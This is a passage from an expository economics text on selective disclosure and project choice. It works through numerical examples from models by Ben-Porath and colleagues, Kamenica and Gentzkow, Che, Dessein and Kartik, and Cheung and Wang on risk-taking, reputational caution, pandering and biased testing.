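|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 964 | 532 | 1/2 | 748 |
| Middle | about 843 | 0 | 7/8 | 738 |
| Worst | 868.5 | 171 | 4/5 | 729 |

Suppose q₁ = 1/2. If α is between 5/24 and 1/4, choosing the best project is the only equilibrium in which the sender does not randomise. If α is between 1/4 and 1/3, always choosing the middle project is also an equilibrium.

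A receiver who expects the middle project values silence at 656. At that value, a sender with evidence gets an average belief of 826 from the worst project, 820 from the middle one and 810 from the best one. With α below 1/4 she would switch to the worst project, so the receiver could not keep expecting the middle one. Raising α stops that switch before α is high enough to move her to the best project. The loss is only 10 out of 748, but the example shows that a small improvement in a sender's motives does not always improve her choices. In the more restrictive model of *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, which has a single equilibrium, a manager who cares less about the share price is less likely to choose the riskier project.

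### When only an opponent has evidence

An incumbent politician faces an opponent who may also find out how a policy is going, and a project manager may have a rival who wants the job. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this opponent the challenger. The challenger has proof of the outcome with probability q₂. The challenger gains when the receiver thinks worse of the project, and so shows results below x̂ and hides results above it.

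If the sender never has evidence, the receiver's belief has a ceiling at x̂ instead of a floor. Silence becomes good news, because the challenger may be hiding a success. If the challenger has evidence half the time, the receiver values the gamble on 0 or 6 at 4 after silence, above its prior expected value of 3.

A wider spread of outcomes now hurts the sender, because her failures may become known but her successes will not. Theorem 3 of the paper reverses the earlier result on risk. If all projects have the same lowest and highest outcomes and one is strongly riskier than another, she never chooses the riskier one.

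This caution can cost her almost everything. Suppose that α = 0, the challenger always has evidence, and the sender can have either a certain 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal chance. The receiver expects the certain 1, so he believes 1 if the challenger shows nothing. If she secretly gambles:

- When the outcome is 0, the challenger shows it, and the receiver believes 0.
- When the outcome is 100, the challenger hides it, and the receiver still believes 1.

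Gambling gives her an average of 0.5, so she stays with the certain 1 and passes up a project worth 50. Replacing the 1 with 0.01 would not change her decision, because gambling would still halve her average payoff.

Unravelling fails here, even though everyone knows that the challenger has evidence, because it works only for results that the receiver thinks possible. He is sure that she chose the certain 1, so it does not occur to him that the challenger might be hiding a 100. If he expected her to gamble, he would take the challenger's silence to mean a 100, and she would get 50 by gambling. That is also an equilibrium, so she can be stuck in the bad equilibrium just because the receiver expects her to choose the certain 1.

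The trap can arise even when no project has a certain outcome. In the draft by Ben-Porath and colleagues, the cautious project pays 1 or 3 with equal chance, and the gamble again pays 0 or 100. The receiver takes silence to mean 3, so the sender averages 1.5 from gambling and 2 from the cautious project, and she keeps the cautious project. If every project had the same possible outcomes and the challenger always had evidence, only the first-best choice would be an equilibrium. That result fails if there is any chance that the challenger has no evidence.

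A little concern for the truth is enough to rescue the sender in the example with the certain 1, where she would switch to the gamble once α exceeded 1/99. With other lists of projects she needs more. Ben-Porath and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that the guaranteed share of the first-best payoff is

α / [α + (1 − α)q₂].

This share falls steadily as the challenger becomes better informed, and it equals α when the challenger always has evidence. At α = 1/4, the sender may then keep only 25%, compared with 75% in the worst case where she alone has evidence. Against a challenger who always has evidence, for example, she would choose a project that pays 1 for certain over one that pays 390 one time in 100 and is worth 3.9 on average. The riskier project would give her 0.975 through the real outcome and less than 0.01 through the receiver's belief.

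When only the challenger has evidence, the guarantee is much weaker because nobody will publicise a success. The sender cannot correct low expectations before the outcome becomes public. If she had her own evidence, she could choose the best project and, when proof turned up, show what it achieved, even if the receiver had expected something worse.

### When both sides may have evidence

If the sender and the challenger may both have evidence, then for any given result, only one of them wants to reveal it. The sender reveals a result above x̂ if it has proof, which happens with probability q₁, and the challenger reveals a result below x̂ if it has proof, which happens with probability q₂.

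The direction of the bias therefore depends on which side is better informed. If q₁ is larger, successes are more likely to come out than failures, and the sender takes too much risk. She takes too little if q₂ is larger, because failures are then more likely to come out. If the two are equal, good and bad results are equally likely to come out, as in the benchmark where the sender has no control over disclosure, so she chooses the first-best project. This is the corollary to Ben-Porath and colleagues' Theorem 5, and it holds for every list of projects unless α, q₁ and q₂ are all zero. It holds whether the two sides find their evidence independently or get it from the same source.

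To see the challenger's effect in numbers, consider again the choice between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6, with α = 0 and q₁ = 1/2. Without a challenger, the sender always gambles and gets 3. Now suppose that a challenger has evidence with probability 1/4 and that the receiver expects the certain 4, so x̂ is 4. If she secretly gambles:

- When the outcome is 6, she can prove it half the time, and the receiver's belief averages 5.
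- When the outcome is 0, the challenger can prove it a quarter of the time, and the belief averages 3.

Her overall average is 4, the same as the safe project gives her. She no longer gains by switching, so the safe project becomes an equilibrium, and here it is the only one. A less informed challenger helps only partly. If q₂ were 1/8, she would gamble two-thirds of the time, and the average outcome would be 3.33.

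The challenger needs only half as much access as the sender here because the gamble is poor. Success is worth 2 more than the receiver believes after silence, while failure is worth 4 less, so a published failure hurts her twice as much as a published success helps her.

This advantage shrinks when the gamble is better. If the risky project paid 0 or 7.8, she would gain 3.8 from a success and still lose 4 from a failure, so the challenger would need 95% of her access. As the gamble's average approaches 4, the access the challenger needs approaches hers. A guarantee that covers every possible list of projects must include these close cases, so it requires equal access.

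Long shots can cause larger losses even with the same challenger. Suppose α = 0, q₁ = 1/2 and q₂ = 1/4 still hold, but the sender chooses between a certain payoff of 1.33 and a project that yields 100 with probability 1/100. She chooses the project, whose average payoff of 1 is only 75% of the first-best payoff.

Theorem 5 explains why the figure is 75%. If the sender is at least as well informed as the challenger, the equilibria are the same as in a game without a challenger in which

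- the weight on the truth is α + (1 − α)q₂, and
- the chance that the sender has evidence is (q₁ − q₂)/(1 − q₂).

The challenger thus makes the sender behave as if she cared more about the real outcome and had evidence less often. In the example, the adjusted weight is 1/4 and the adjusted chance of evidence is 1/3. The earlier table gives 75% for these values. If the challenger is better informed, swapping q₁ and q₂ in the same formulas gives a game in which only the challenger has evidence.

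For a sender with α = 0 and q₁ = 1/2, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the challenger has evidence (q₂) | Direction of the bias | Guaranteed share for any list of projects | Share kept when choosing between the certain 4 and the gamble on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too risky | 67% | 75% |
| 1/8 | Too risky | 70% | 83% |
| 1/4 | Too risky | 75% | 100% |
| 3/8 | Too risky | 83% | 100% |
| 1/2 | None | 100% | 100% |
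| 3/4 | Too cautious | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | Too cautious | 50% | 100% |

The last column stays at 100% for a very well-informed challenger because the safe project is the best one on this list. If the best project were a gamble, the same challenger might deter the sender from choosing it.

The challenger's access to evidence can be useful without fully matching the other side's. The guarantee is already 92% at q₂ = 0.45. Once the two sides have equal access, however, making the challenger better informed lowers the guarantee, so more scrutiny by opponents does not always help.

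Ben-Porath and colleagues think equal access matters most where a contract cannot correct the sender's incentives, as in elections. Voters cannot tie a politician's pay to the eventual results of her policies, but a free press may help give her opponents the same access to information. Her chance of proving a success has to match their chance of proving a failure. Opponents who learn a lot about her successes but cannot document her failures do nothing to discourage her from gambling.

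## Which other projects does selective disclosure favour?

So far, the sender has had the same chance of obtaining proof whichever project she chose. In practice, some projects produce presentable results within months, while others produce nothing until the final outcome is public. When Ben-Porath and colleagues let the chance of evidence, q₁, vary between projects, the sender favours those likely to give her evidence she can show. In another version of their model, each project has two goals, and she favours the project that does better on the harder goal.

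### Projects that yield evidence

Because the sender can withhold evidence, having it never hurts her. Its value to her is

(1 − α) × q₁ × (the average amount by which the outcome exceeds x̂),

where x̂ is the belief after silence and outcomes below it count as an excess of zero. If two projects offer the same lottery over outcomes, the one with the higher q₁ is therefore at least as good for her. Theorem 6 of the paper is that she never chooses the one with the lower q₁ in any equilibrium, provided that α is below 1 and the outcome is uncertain. Projects with a certain outcome are an exception because a receiver who already expects that outcome learns nothing from proof of it.

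Choosing between two identical lotteries costs nothing, but the sender's preference is strict, so she will also give up some value to get evidence. Suppose α = 0. One project pays 0 or 6 with equal chance and yields proof half the time. Another pays 0 or 9 with equal chance but yields proof only a quarter of the time. If the receiver expects the first project, x̂ is 2, and her average payoffs are:

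- 2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × (6 − 2) = 3 from the first project
- 2 + 1/4 × 1/2 × (9 − 2) = 2.875 from the second project

She stays with the first project, although the second is worth 4.5 on average. But if the receiver expected the second project, he would estimate its value at 3.86 when she disclosed nothing, and she would get 4.5 from the second project and 4.39 from the first. Both choices are equilibria, so she may choose the worse project only because the receiver expects it.

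Differences in evidence between projects can also lead the sender to choose the gamble on 0 or 6 over the certain 4 in every equilibrium. Suppose the gamble always yields proof and the certain 4 never does. A receiver who expects the gamble takes silence to mean a 0, so a sender who secretly chose the certain 4 would get 4α. Gambling gives her 3, so she gambles if α is at most 3/4. If he expects the certain 4 instead, he takes silence to mean a 4, and gambling gives her 3α + 5(1 − α). This is more than 4 when α is below 1/2, so gambling is then the only equilibrium.

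The receiver's suspicion of silence now makes the certain 4 less attractive to the sender, although it made the certain 4 more attractive when both projects yielded proof equally often, because she could usually prove it.

The possible loss is larger than before. Ben-Porath and colleagues show in Theorem 7 that the sender is guaranteed only a share α of the first-best payoff, and that no higher guarantee is possible. She gets at least this share because she can always choose the first-best project, which gives her α times its expected outcome even if the receiver then believes 0. At α = 1/4, for instance, she may choose a fully documented gamble on 0 or 2 over a certain 4. The gamble gives her 1, and the certain 4 would also give her 4 × 1/4 = 1 if the receiver believed 0, so she has no reason to switch.

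If α is 0, she may lose everything, whereas she kept at least half when all projects were equally easy to document. That guarantee relied on her being able to prove the best project's results as often as those of the project she chose. A loss as large as the one in the last example depends on the receiver expecting the gamble. If he expected the certain 4, she would not choose a gamble that pays at most 2.

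In the benchmark where publication does not depend on the result, a project is at no disadvantage for being hard to observe. Suppose the receiver saw the gamble's result 90% of the time, whether good or bad, and never saw an early result from the certain 4. If he expected her to choose the gamble, he would value silence at 3, and she would choose the certain 4 if she cared at all about the real outcome. If she instead has the evidence 90% of the time and chooses whether to disclose it, he values silence at only 0.55.

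A sender may also be able to improve her access to evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that if she could do this openly and at no cost, she would commit to always having evidence, and unravelling would lead her to the first-best project. Secret, costly evidence-gathering can be wasteful. Suppose she has the project that pays 0 or 6, cares only about the receiver's belief, and can pay 0.3 to raise her chance of proof from 1/4 to 1/2. If the receiver thinks the chance is 1/4, the extra evidence is worth 0.43 to her, so she pays. Once he expects her to pay, x̂, his belief when she discloses nothing, falls from 2.57 to 2. Stopping would then lose her 0.5 and save only 0.3, so she keeps paying. His belief still averages 3, which leaves her with 2.7 after the payment.

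*The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* finds this kind of overspending even though information in its model helps managers decide how much to invest in a project they have already chosen. Managers gather more information than that decision justifies because they can hide bad news and appear to have learned nothing. They gather more when they have chosen the riskier project.

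Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, reach a related conclusion about investment. Publishing more figures can hurt a firm even if publication is free, because only some information is verifiable and the manager may cut investment to improve that part. She would do better to commit to publishing little, but investors would not believe her, since she would still want to publish good figures when she had them.

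### The harder of two goals

A political leader's choices may affect both the economy and foreign affairs. Ben-Porath and colleagues model this with projects that can succeed or fail on each of two goals. Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0, so a project is worth 0, 1 or 2. The sender has proof of the result on each goal with probability q₁, independently of the other goal and of the result. She can therefore show a success on one goal while hiding a failure on the other.

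Suppose the first project has a 0.8 chance of success on the easier goal and 0.2 on the harder one. The second project has chances of 0.7 and 0.3. Both average one success. The sender shows every success she can prove and hides every failure, so if the receiver expects a goal to succeed with probability p, his belief after silence about it is

p(1 − q₁)/(1 − pq₁).

With q₁ = 1/2, this gives:

| | Easier goal | Harder goal |
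|---|---|---|
| Belief after silence if he expects the first project | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Gain from showing a success | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Belief after silence if he expects the second project | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Gain from showing a success | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Silence about the easier goal does the provider little harm, because success was likely and the receiver attributes much of the silence to a lack of proof rather than failure. Proving success on the easier goal therefore helps her less than proving success on the harder one.

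If the receiver expects the first project and the sender secretly switches to the second, her chance of showing a success falls by 0.05 on the easier goal and rises by 0.05 on the harder one. With α = 0, the switch raises her payoff by 0.05 × (0.89 − 0.33) = 0.028, so choosing the first project cannot be an equilibrium. If the receiver expects the second project, switching to the first would lower her payoff by 0.018, so she stays with the second.

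Theorem 8 generalises this result. If two projects have the same expected number of successes and one goal is harder under both, the sender always chooses the project with the better chance of achieving the harder goal. This holds for every α below 1 and every q₁ strictly between 0 and 1. Ben-Porath and colleagues call the effect "hitting for the fences", after the baseball player who swings for a home run. They consider only equilibria in which the sender shows every success she can prove and no failures, although other equilibria are possible.

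The sender will also accept fewer expected successes to improve her chances on the harder goal. If the second project's chances were 0.7 and 0.26 and α were 0, she would still choose it, although it averages only 0.96 successes. However, the theorem assumes that success is equally easy to prove on both goals. The harder goal loses its appeal if success on it is too difficult to prove. In the original example, she would choose the first project if she could prove success half the time on the easier goal but less than 20% of the time on the harder one.

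Which goal is harder may depend on the project. Suppose the first project still has chances of 0.8 and 0.2 of achieving the two goals, but the second has chances of 0.4 and 0.6. If the receiver expected the second project, the first goal would be harder, and the sender would switch to the first project, which does better on it. If he expected the first project, the second goal would be harder, and she would switch back. She therefore mixes, choosing the first project a quarter of the time according to Theorem 8. Each goal then succeeds half the time, so silence about either is equally damaging. This calculation treats the goals separately. If the receiver also used a success on one goal to guess which project she had chosen, she would choose the first project closer to 23% of the time.

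The preference for harder goals is similar to the preference for risk, but the two can lead to different choices when the harder goal depends on the project. In the original example, where it does not, the second project is riskier, with a 21% chance of two successes and a 21% chance of none, compared with 16% each for the first. When the harder goal does depend on the project, the sender sometimes chooses a project with chances of 0.8 and 0.2 over one with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, although the latter is strongly riskier. Theorem 1, under which she never chooses the less risky project, therefore does not hold when she can disclose part of a result.

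### Investing in order to have something to disclose

A firm may even make a bad investment so that it has something to disclose. Wen (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Investment*, models a firm that can disclose information about an investment only if it makes the investment. According to *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, the investment's cash flow in this model is correlated with that of the firm's existing business. Investors can therefore also learn something about the rest of the firm from news about the investment.

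This can lead to waste. Suppose a firm's existing business is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and the manager knows which but cannot prove it. She can make an investment that loses 1 but whose results would reveal what the business is worth. If no firm invested, investors would value each at 5. A manager with a good business who cares only about the share price will invest and show the results, because this raises the valuation to 9. Investors then value firms that show nothing at 0, which gives her more reason to invest. Firms are worth 4.5 on average instead of 5, because half of them have made a losing investment.

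These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from Wen's paper. The loss of 1 works like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, except that the firm incurs it by investing. Ben-Porath and colleagues distinguish Wen's mechanism, in which the decision to invest determines whether the firm can disclose, from their own, in which the distortion comes from being able to hide a poor result. The closest case in Ben-Porath and colleagues' paper is the choice between the certain 4 without evidence and the fully documented gamble, although there the sender chooses without knowing how a project will turn out.

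### If evidence can be wrong

Noisy evidence can stop the sender from abandoning a project with a guaranteed outcome, but small errors make little difference when all projects have the same possible outcomes. How small they must be depends on what the receiver expects. Suppose he thinks the safe project almost always pays 4 but has a one-in-a-million chance of paying 6, and one reading in 10,000 wrongly shows a 6. He then thinks a reading of 6 has only about a 1% chance of being genuine, so it raises his belief from 4 to just 4.02. With q₁ = 1/2, the sender needs to put a weight of only 1% on the real outcome to keep him from switching to the gamble on 0 or 6, compared with one third if the evidence were perfect. So even with quite accurate evidence, the sender can be nearly as unlikely to abandon a very reliable project as one with a guaranteed outcome.

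This protection requires errors that lead the receiver to discount the reading. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that noise changes nothing if the early figures are an unbiased forecast and the final outcome differs from them only through later luck. The figures are then the receiver's best estimate, so the receiver treats a reading of 6 as a 6, however uncertain the final outcome remains.

Noise does not lead the sender to choose the certain 4 if that project never yields evidence. She could have a reading to show only if she had gambled, so any reading would reveal her choice, and the receiver would have no reason to dismiss a 6 as an error.

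The preference for harder goals can persist even with a lot of noise. In the example with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose one reading in five is wrong. Showing a success then raises the receiver's belief by 0.41 on the harder goal and 0.29 on the easier one, so she still prefers the project that does better on the harder goal.

Bertomeu and colleagues find that if senders stay silent only because they may lack evidence, they disclose more when investors' reading is noisier. The firms in this analysis have a given value and do not choose projects, so the result does not show whether the extra disclosure would improve project choices.

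## When does concern about being judged make people too cautious?

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, the sender gambles because the receiver cannot see which project she chose. If he could, he would take her choice into account when interpreting her silence. However much she hid, his belief would average 4 if she chose the certain 4 and 3 if she chose the gamble on 0 or 6, so she would choose the certain 4. But when he can see her choice, he can also infer something about her from it, such as how able she is, and this can make her too cautious.

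According to *Endogenous Vindication* (2025), Holmström and Ricart i Costa argued in 1986 that a manager's concern for her career can distort which project she picks, because the investment affects the information others use to judge her ability.

### Low risk as a sign of ability

Suppose people know how able they are, outsiders do not, and everyone sees the results. Able people want their results to reflect ability rather than luck, while less able people want luck to hide their lack of ability. Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser (2004), in *The Ecology of Risk Taking*, analyse the case where outsiders cannot see how much risk each person took. If outsiders have no strong opinion about people in advance, the able take little risk and the less able take a lot. The same three economists later assumed that outsiders can see the level of risk, and concluded that everyone would then tend to be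 cautious.

In a simplified example, half of all senders are able. Each sender chooses either a normal or a cautious level of risk, and the cautious level lowers her expected output by 0.5. Outsiders see whether her result is good or poor.

| Level of risk | Chance of a good result if able | Chance of a good result if less able |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 30% |
| Cautious | 90% | 10% |

A sender's reputation is worth 10 times the probability that outsiders give to her being able. If they can see the level of risk, the argument runs as follows:

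1. If everyone takes the normal level, a good result raises that probability from 50% to 70%, and a poor one lowers it to 30%. An able sender's reputation is then worth 5.8 on average, and a less able sender's 4.2.
2. If everyone is cautious, the two probabilities are 90% and 10%. The able now average 8.2 and the less able 1.8. The able gain 2.4 at a cost of 0.5, so they prefer this.
3. The less able are worse off, but a less able sender who went back to the normal level would give herself away, and her reputation would be worth nothing. Copying the able gives her 1.8 at a cost of 0.5, so she copies them.

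Reputations still average 5, but everyone now produces 0.5 less. Because caution reduces output equally in both groups, it cannot separate them the way education separated workers in Spence's model.

If outsiders could not see the level of risk, a less able sender would return to the normal level, which would save her 0.5 and triple her chance of a good result. An able sender would stay cautious.

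The visible case has several equilibria, which weakens the argument. Besides the cautious equilibrium, there is one in which everyone takes the normal level of risk, if outsiders would treat unusual caution as a sign of low ability, and there are others with too much risk. The three economists argue that able people would settle on the cautious level that suits them best and the others would have to follow. They concede that the standard tests for ruling out equilibria do not help here, so the case for caution rests on this informal argument. They suggest it might explain why France's elite colleges have kept much the same entrance examinations since Napoleon's time, since students who chose an alternative would mark themselves as weak.

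The evidence so far is mostly about hidden risk. Degeorge and colleagues examined 2,462 firms over 24 years and found that better firms had less variable performance. This fits their model, but good firms may be steadier for reasons unrelated to reputation. Chevalier and Ellison found in 1997 that mutual fund managers with poor results by September took more risk in the last quarter, while those with good results took less. This finding is more telling because it concerns changes within a single year. Cheap, widely available risk ratings might make these last-quarter gambles rarer.

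### When reputation does not favour safety

Concern about being judged does not necessarily make people cautious when they are unsure of their own ability. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (2025) analyses a case in which a safe project reveals nothing about ability, and outsiders are equally likely to see a success and a failure. A risky project can then raise or lower a person's reputation, but does not change it on average.

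Whether an employee avoids a risky project depends on how her pay and career depend on her reputation. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that she is able, and the project would move this to 80% or 20% with equal probability. If her pay rises in proportion to her reputation, she does not mind either way. If she would lose her job below 30%, she avoids the project. If she would instead win a promotion above 70%, she takes it.

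Caution can also come from an imbalance in what outsiders see. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), clients act more fully on the advice of a well-regarded expert, so her failures are more visible and she becomes more cautious as her reputation grows. This result requires that, for such an expert, a failure is stronger evidence of low ability than a success is of high ability. The paper includes a counterexample in which this condition fails and the expert can become less cautious as her reputation grows.

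*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) finds that advisers can also become cautious because they know how confident they are in a particular recommendation. Suppose risky recommendations succeed 80% of the time on average, and a success raises an adviser's reputation from 50 to 55 while a failure lowers it to 30. The average adviser who recommends a risky option can expect her reputation to stay at 50, since 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. But an adviser who gives her own recommendation only a 60% chance expects to end up at 45, because outsiders cannot see that she was less sure than her colleagues and judge her failure as harshly as theirs. She may therefore recommend the safe option even though the risky one has a positive expected value.

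### Choosing what looks good in advance

A visible choice also reveals what the sender knows. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, show that managers who care about the current share price may make the choice the market favours, even when their own better information supports a different one.

For example, suppose exactly one of two projects, A and B, will succeed, and investors give A a 70% chance. The manager has private information that is right 80% of the time. When it favors B, B has a 63% chance of success and is the better choice. But if investors thought she always followed her information, they would give her project a 90% chance of success if she chose A and only 63% if she chose B. If she cares only about how likely investors think her project is to succeed, she chooses A even when her information favors B.

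Investors understand this and go back to valuing A at 70%. She still cannot gain by choosing B, because they would value it at no more than 63%. Her projects now succeed 70% of the time instead of 80%. Brandenburger and Polak find that the market's view may prevail even when very many informed firms face a similar decision.

The same thing can happen when the sender only gives advice and cares about the real outcome. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies a sender who recommends one of several projects to a receiver. The sender and receiver agree on which projects are better, but the receiver has an alternative, such as keeping his money, that is worth nothing to the sender.

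One application is a hiring committee that recommends a candidate to a dean. The dean can leave the post empty, and the committee ignores what filling it costs him. Suppose a candidate from a well-known university is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1.5, a candidate from a lesser-known university is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and filling the post costs 0.9. Only the committee knows what each candidate is worth.

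1. If the committee always recommended the better candidate, the lesser-known one would be worth 0.83 on average when recommended. The dean would refuse him.
2. The dean would accept the well-known candidate. The committee therefore has a reason to recommend her even when the other candidate is somewhat better.
3. This makes the rarer recommendations of the lesser-known candidate more convincing. In the best equilibrium for both sides, the committee recommends him only if he is worth at least 1.4 times as much as his rival. He is then worth 0.9 on average, and the dean accepts him 71% of the time.

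Che and colleagues call this pandering. It helps both the conventional candidate and the lesser-known one, whom the dean would never accept if the committee were truthful.

Pandering can also favour a riskier project over a conventional or safer one, even when the riskier project has the lower expected value. In another of their examples, project one is worth 1 or 7 and project two is worth 4 or 6, with each value equally likely. Project two is better on average, and project one is better only when it is worth 7. If the sender were truthful, a recommended project one would be worth 7, and a recommended project two would be worth 5 on average. If the receiver's alternative is worth 5.2, the sender panders towards project one, because a recommendation makes that project look better. She recommends project one a third of the time even when it is worth 1 and project two is worth 4.

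The receiver's payoff averages 5.75 in this equilibrium. If he gave up his right to refuse, the sender would always choose the better project, and the receiver would get 6. Che and colleagues show that, under conditions that hold for many common distributions, the receiver does better by handing over the decision than by taking advice whenever the best equilibrium involves pandering.

They also find that the sender never gains by hiding that a project exists, because her recommendation is more convincing when she has chosen from a stronger list. Hiding a project can help her, however, if others can later hold the rejected projects against her.

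### Judged with hindsight

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) models a manager who values real outcomes exactly as her investor does. She decides which projects to generate, receives private information about them, and then implements one. Once the state of the market is known, critics compare her result with the best that any of her options could have achieved. This criticism lowers her payoff by K times the difference, so at K = 1, being criticized for a shortfall of 1 hurts her as much as a real loss of 1.

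In their example, a legacy project pays 4 whatever happens, and a novel one pays 8 in a good market and 0 in a bad one. The two markets are equally likely, and the manager's information about which is coming is right three quarters of the time. If it is favourable, the novel project is worth 6 on average, so she implements it. If it is unfavourable, the novel project is worth only 2, so she implements the legacy project. Out of eight decisions, she can expect:

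- Three with the novel project in a good market. She gets 8, the best available.
- One with the novel project in a bad market. She gets 0, and the legacy project would have paid 4.
- Three with the legacy project in a bad market. She gets 4, the best available.
- One with the legacy project in a good market. She gets 4, and the novel project would have paid 8.

These average 5, compared with 4 if she had generated only the legacy project. In hindsight, two of the eight decisions fall short by 4 each, an average of 1 per decision across all eight. The disclosure rules determine how much of this critics can see.

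| Projects generated | What goes on the record | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | 5 − K |
| Both | The legacy project, and the novel one only if implemented | 5 − K/2 |
| Legacy only | Legacy | 4 |

If she can keep a rejected novel project off the record, she can hide the last of the four cases, in which she passed up a project worth 8. She then generates the novel project whenever K is below 2, rather than only when K is below 1, as she does if she must disclose every option. Compulsory disclosure therefore leads her to generate fewer projects when K is between 1 and 2. At K = 1.5, generating both projects is worth 4.25 to her with confidentiality but 3.5 under compulsory disclosure, which is less than the 4 she gets from the legacy project alone. An investor who requires full disclosure therefore sees only the legacy project and loses a fifth of the value.

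When K is above 2, confidentiality does not help, because it cannot protect the manager if she implements the novel project and it fails. The example also leaves out the benefits of a fuller record, such as what colleagues could learn from rejected projects. If the manager shared in those benefits and they were worth more than K/2, she would disclose the rejected project voluntarily.

Once the decision-maker has generated both projects, scrutiny does not change which one she implements, because critics use the same benchmark whichever she picks. The loss comes from projects she never generated, and an auditor who knew her information would find nothing wrong with any of her decisions.

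She has no reason to avoid new options that could never look best in hindsight. A compromise project that paid 7.5 in a good market and 3.5 in a bad one would never pay more than both of the others, yet it would be her best choice whatever information she received. Cheung and Wang call this attitude conservatism, meaning that a new option can make her worse off only if it might look best in hindsight.

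Even mild scrutiny can lead someone to exclude a novel option that adds little on average. In the medical example, an experimental treatment raises patients' average benefit from 6 to 6.5, but it would sometimes look far better than the treatment the physician chose. She leaves it out once K is above 1/3.

The model's most debatable assumption is that K is given. A receiver who used Bayes' rule and knew how good the manager's information was would expect a quarter of the manager's decisions to look wrong afterwards, and would not blame her for them. Cheung and Wang reply that evaluators often cannot reconstruct what she knew, and that K may also stand for her own regret. There is some support for harsh judgement in hindsight, since Kamin and Rachlinski found in 1995 that people who knew of a bad outcome judged the earlier conduct more severely. Tian and Wang found in 2014 that firms backed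 by venture capitalists who tolerate failure innovate more, especially where the risk of failure is high. That fits the model, but also the older explanation that people explore more when early failure is tolerated and long-run success is rewarded.

### What the receiver sees, and who controls it

Concern about being judged can make people take too little risk or too much, depending on whether the receiver sees the choice, the outcome or the rejected options, and on who decides what the receiver sees.

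| What the receiver sees | Who controls it | Predicted bias |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome, but not the choice | The sender, who can hide failures | Too risky |
| The outcome, but not the choice | A challenger, who can hide successes | Too cautious |
| The outcome, but not the choice | Nobody | None if the sender has no private knowledge of her ability; otherwise the able take less risk and the less able more |
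| The choice, and the outcome if the sender shows it | The sender controls only the outcome | None if the choice reveals nothing about her ability or knowledge |
| The choice and the outcome | Nobody | Too cautious if low risk helps able people stand out |
| The choice, but not yet the outcome | Nobody | Towards what the receiver already favours |
| A recommendation | The sender | Towards the project that looks better when recommended, which may be the riskier one |
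| The choice, the outcome and all rejected options | A disclosure rule | Too few novel projects if scrutiny is strong enough |
| The choice and the outcome, with rejected options optional | The sender controls only the rejected options | As in the row above, but only under stronger scrutiny |

More than one row can apply to the same organisation. A firm may announce conventional projects because investors will judge it by them, but still have reason to gamble on unannounced projects because it can hide their failures.

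## How does a biased tester choose tests and decide when to stop?

In the models so far, the sender chose a project, and evidence about it either reached her or did not. People who run projects usually also decide what a test can detect, how often to run it and when to stop. The effect of these choices is easiest to see when the project is fixed, because the sender can then change what the receiver learns but not what the project is worth.

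### A test chosen in public

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

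His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the possible investigations compare as follows:

| Investigation | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| One that reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
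| The prosecutor's best choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor gets a 60% conviction rate from a judge who knows that 70% of defendants are innocent. She also knows he designed the investigation to get convictions, but half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. If it incriminated any more innocent people, she would acquit everyone. Her verdicts are no more accurate than if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits.

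The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts once she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. A result that makes her surer of innocence does not hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway, and he can use the other results to raise her belief in guilt to exactly 50%. A manager whose pay rises in proportion to investors' belief cannot gain this way, because a test cannot raise their belief on average if they know about it and see its result.

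Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot conceal the test result. If the judge knew about the test, concealing its result would not help him anyway, because she would take his silence to mean that the result favoured the defendant. But concealment can help him if she does not know about the test.

Suppose the prosecutor can secretly repeat the test when the first result clears the defendant, and errors in the two runs are independent. An innocent defendant then escapes only if both results clear him, which happens with probability (4/7)², or about 33%. The prosecutor can produce an incriminating result against all 30 guilty defendants and 47 of the 70 innocent ones. Only 39% of these defendants are guilty, so a judge who knew about the second try would acquit them all. The conviction rate therefore falls from 60% to zero if the prosecutor cannot commit to a single test.

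The prosecutor could persuade the judge again with a stricter test. If she knows that he has two tries, he can use a test that incriminates 24% of innocent defendants each time. Over two tries it incriminates 43% of them, and the conviction rate is again 60%. But she has to know how many tries he has, because in ten tries the same test would incriminate 94% of innocent defendants.

### Repeating a test in secret

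If each test costs the sender something, the receiver can work out how long the sender would keep testing. In *Strategic private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study a sender who privately runs a series of imperfect tests and can hide unfavourable results. They find that if the tests are accurate enough, she can still persuade the receiver by showing him enough favourable results.

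Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time and costs 1, and persuading the receiver is worth 20 to the sender. For simplicity, suppose also that the sender knows whether her project is good. A favourable result takes 1.25 tests on average if the project is good and 5 if it is bad, so five favourable results cost an average of 6.25 for a good project and 25 for a bad one. Since 25 is more than persuasion is worth, only a sender with a good project would collect five, and the receiver can trust those results.

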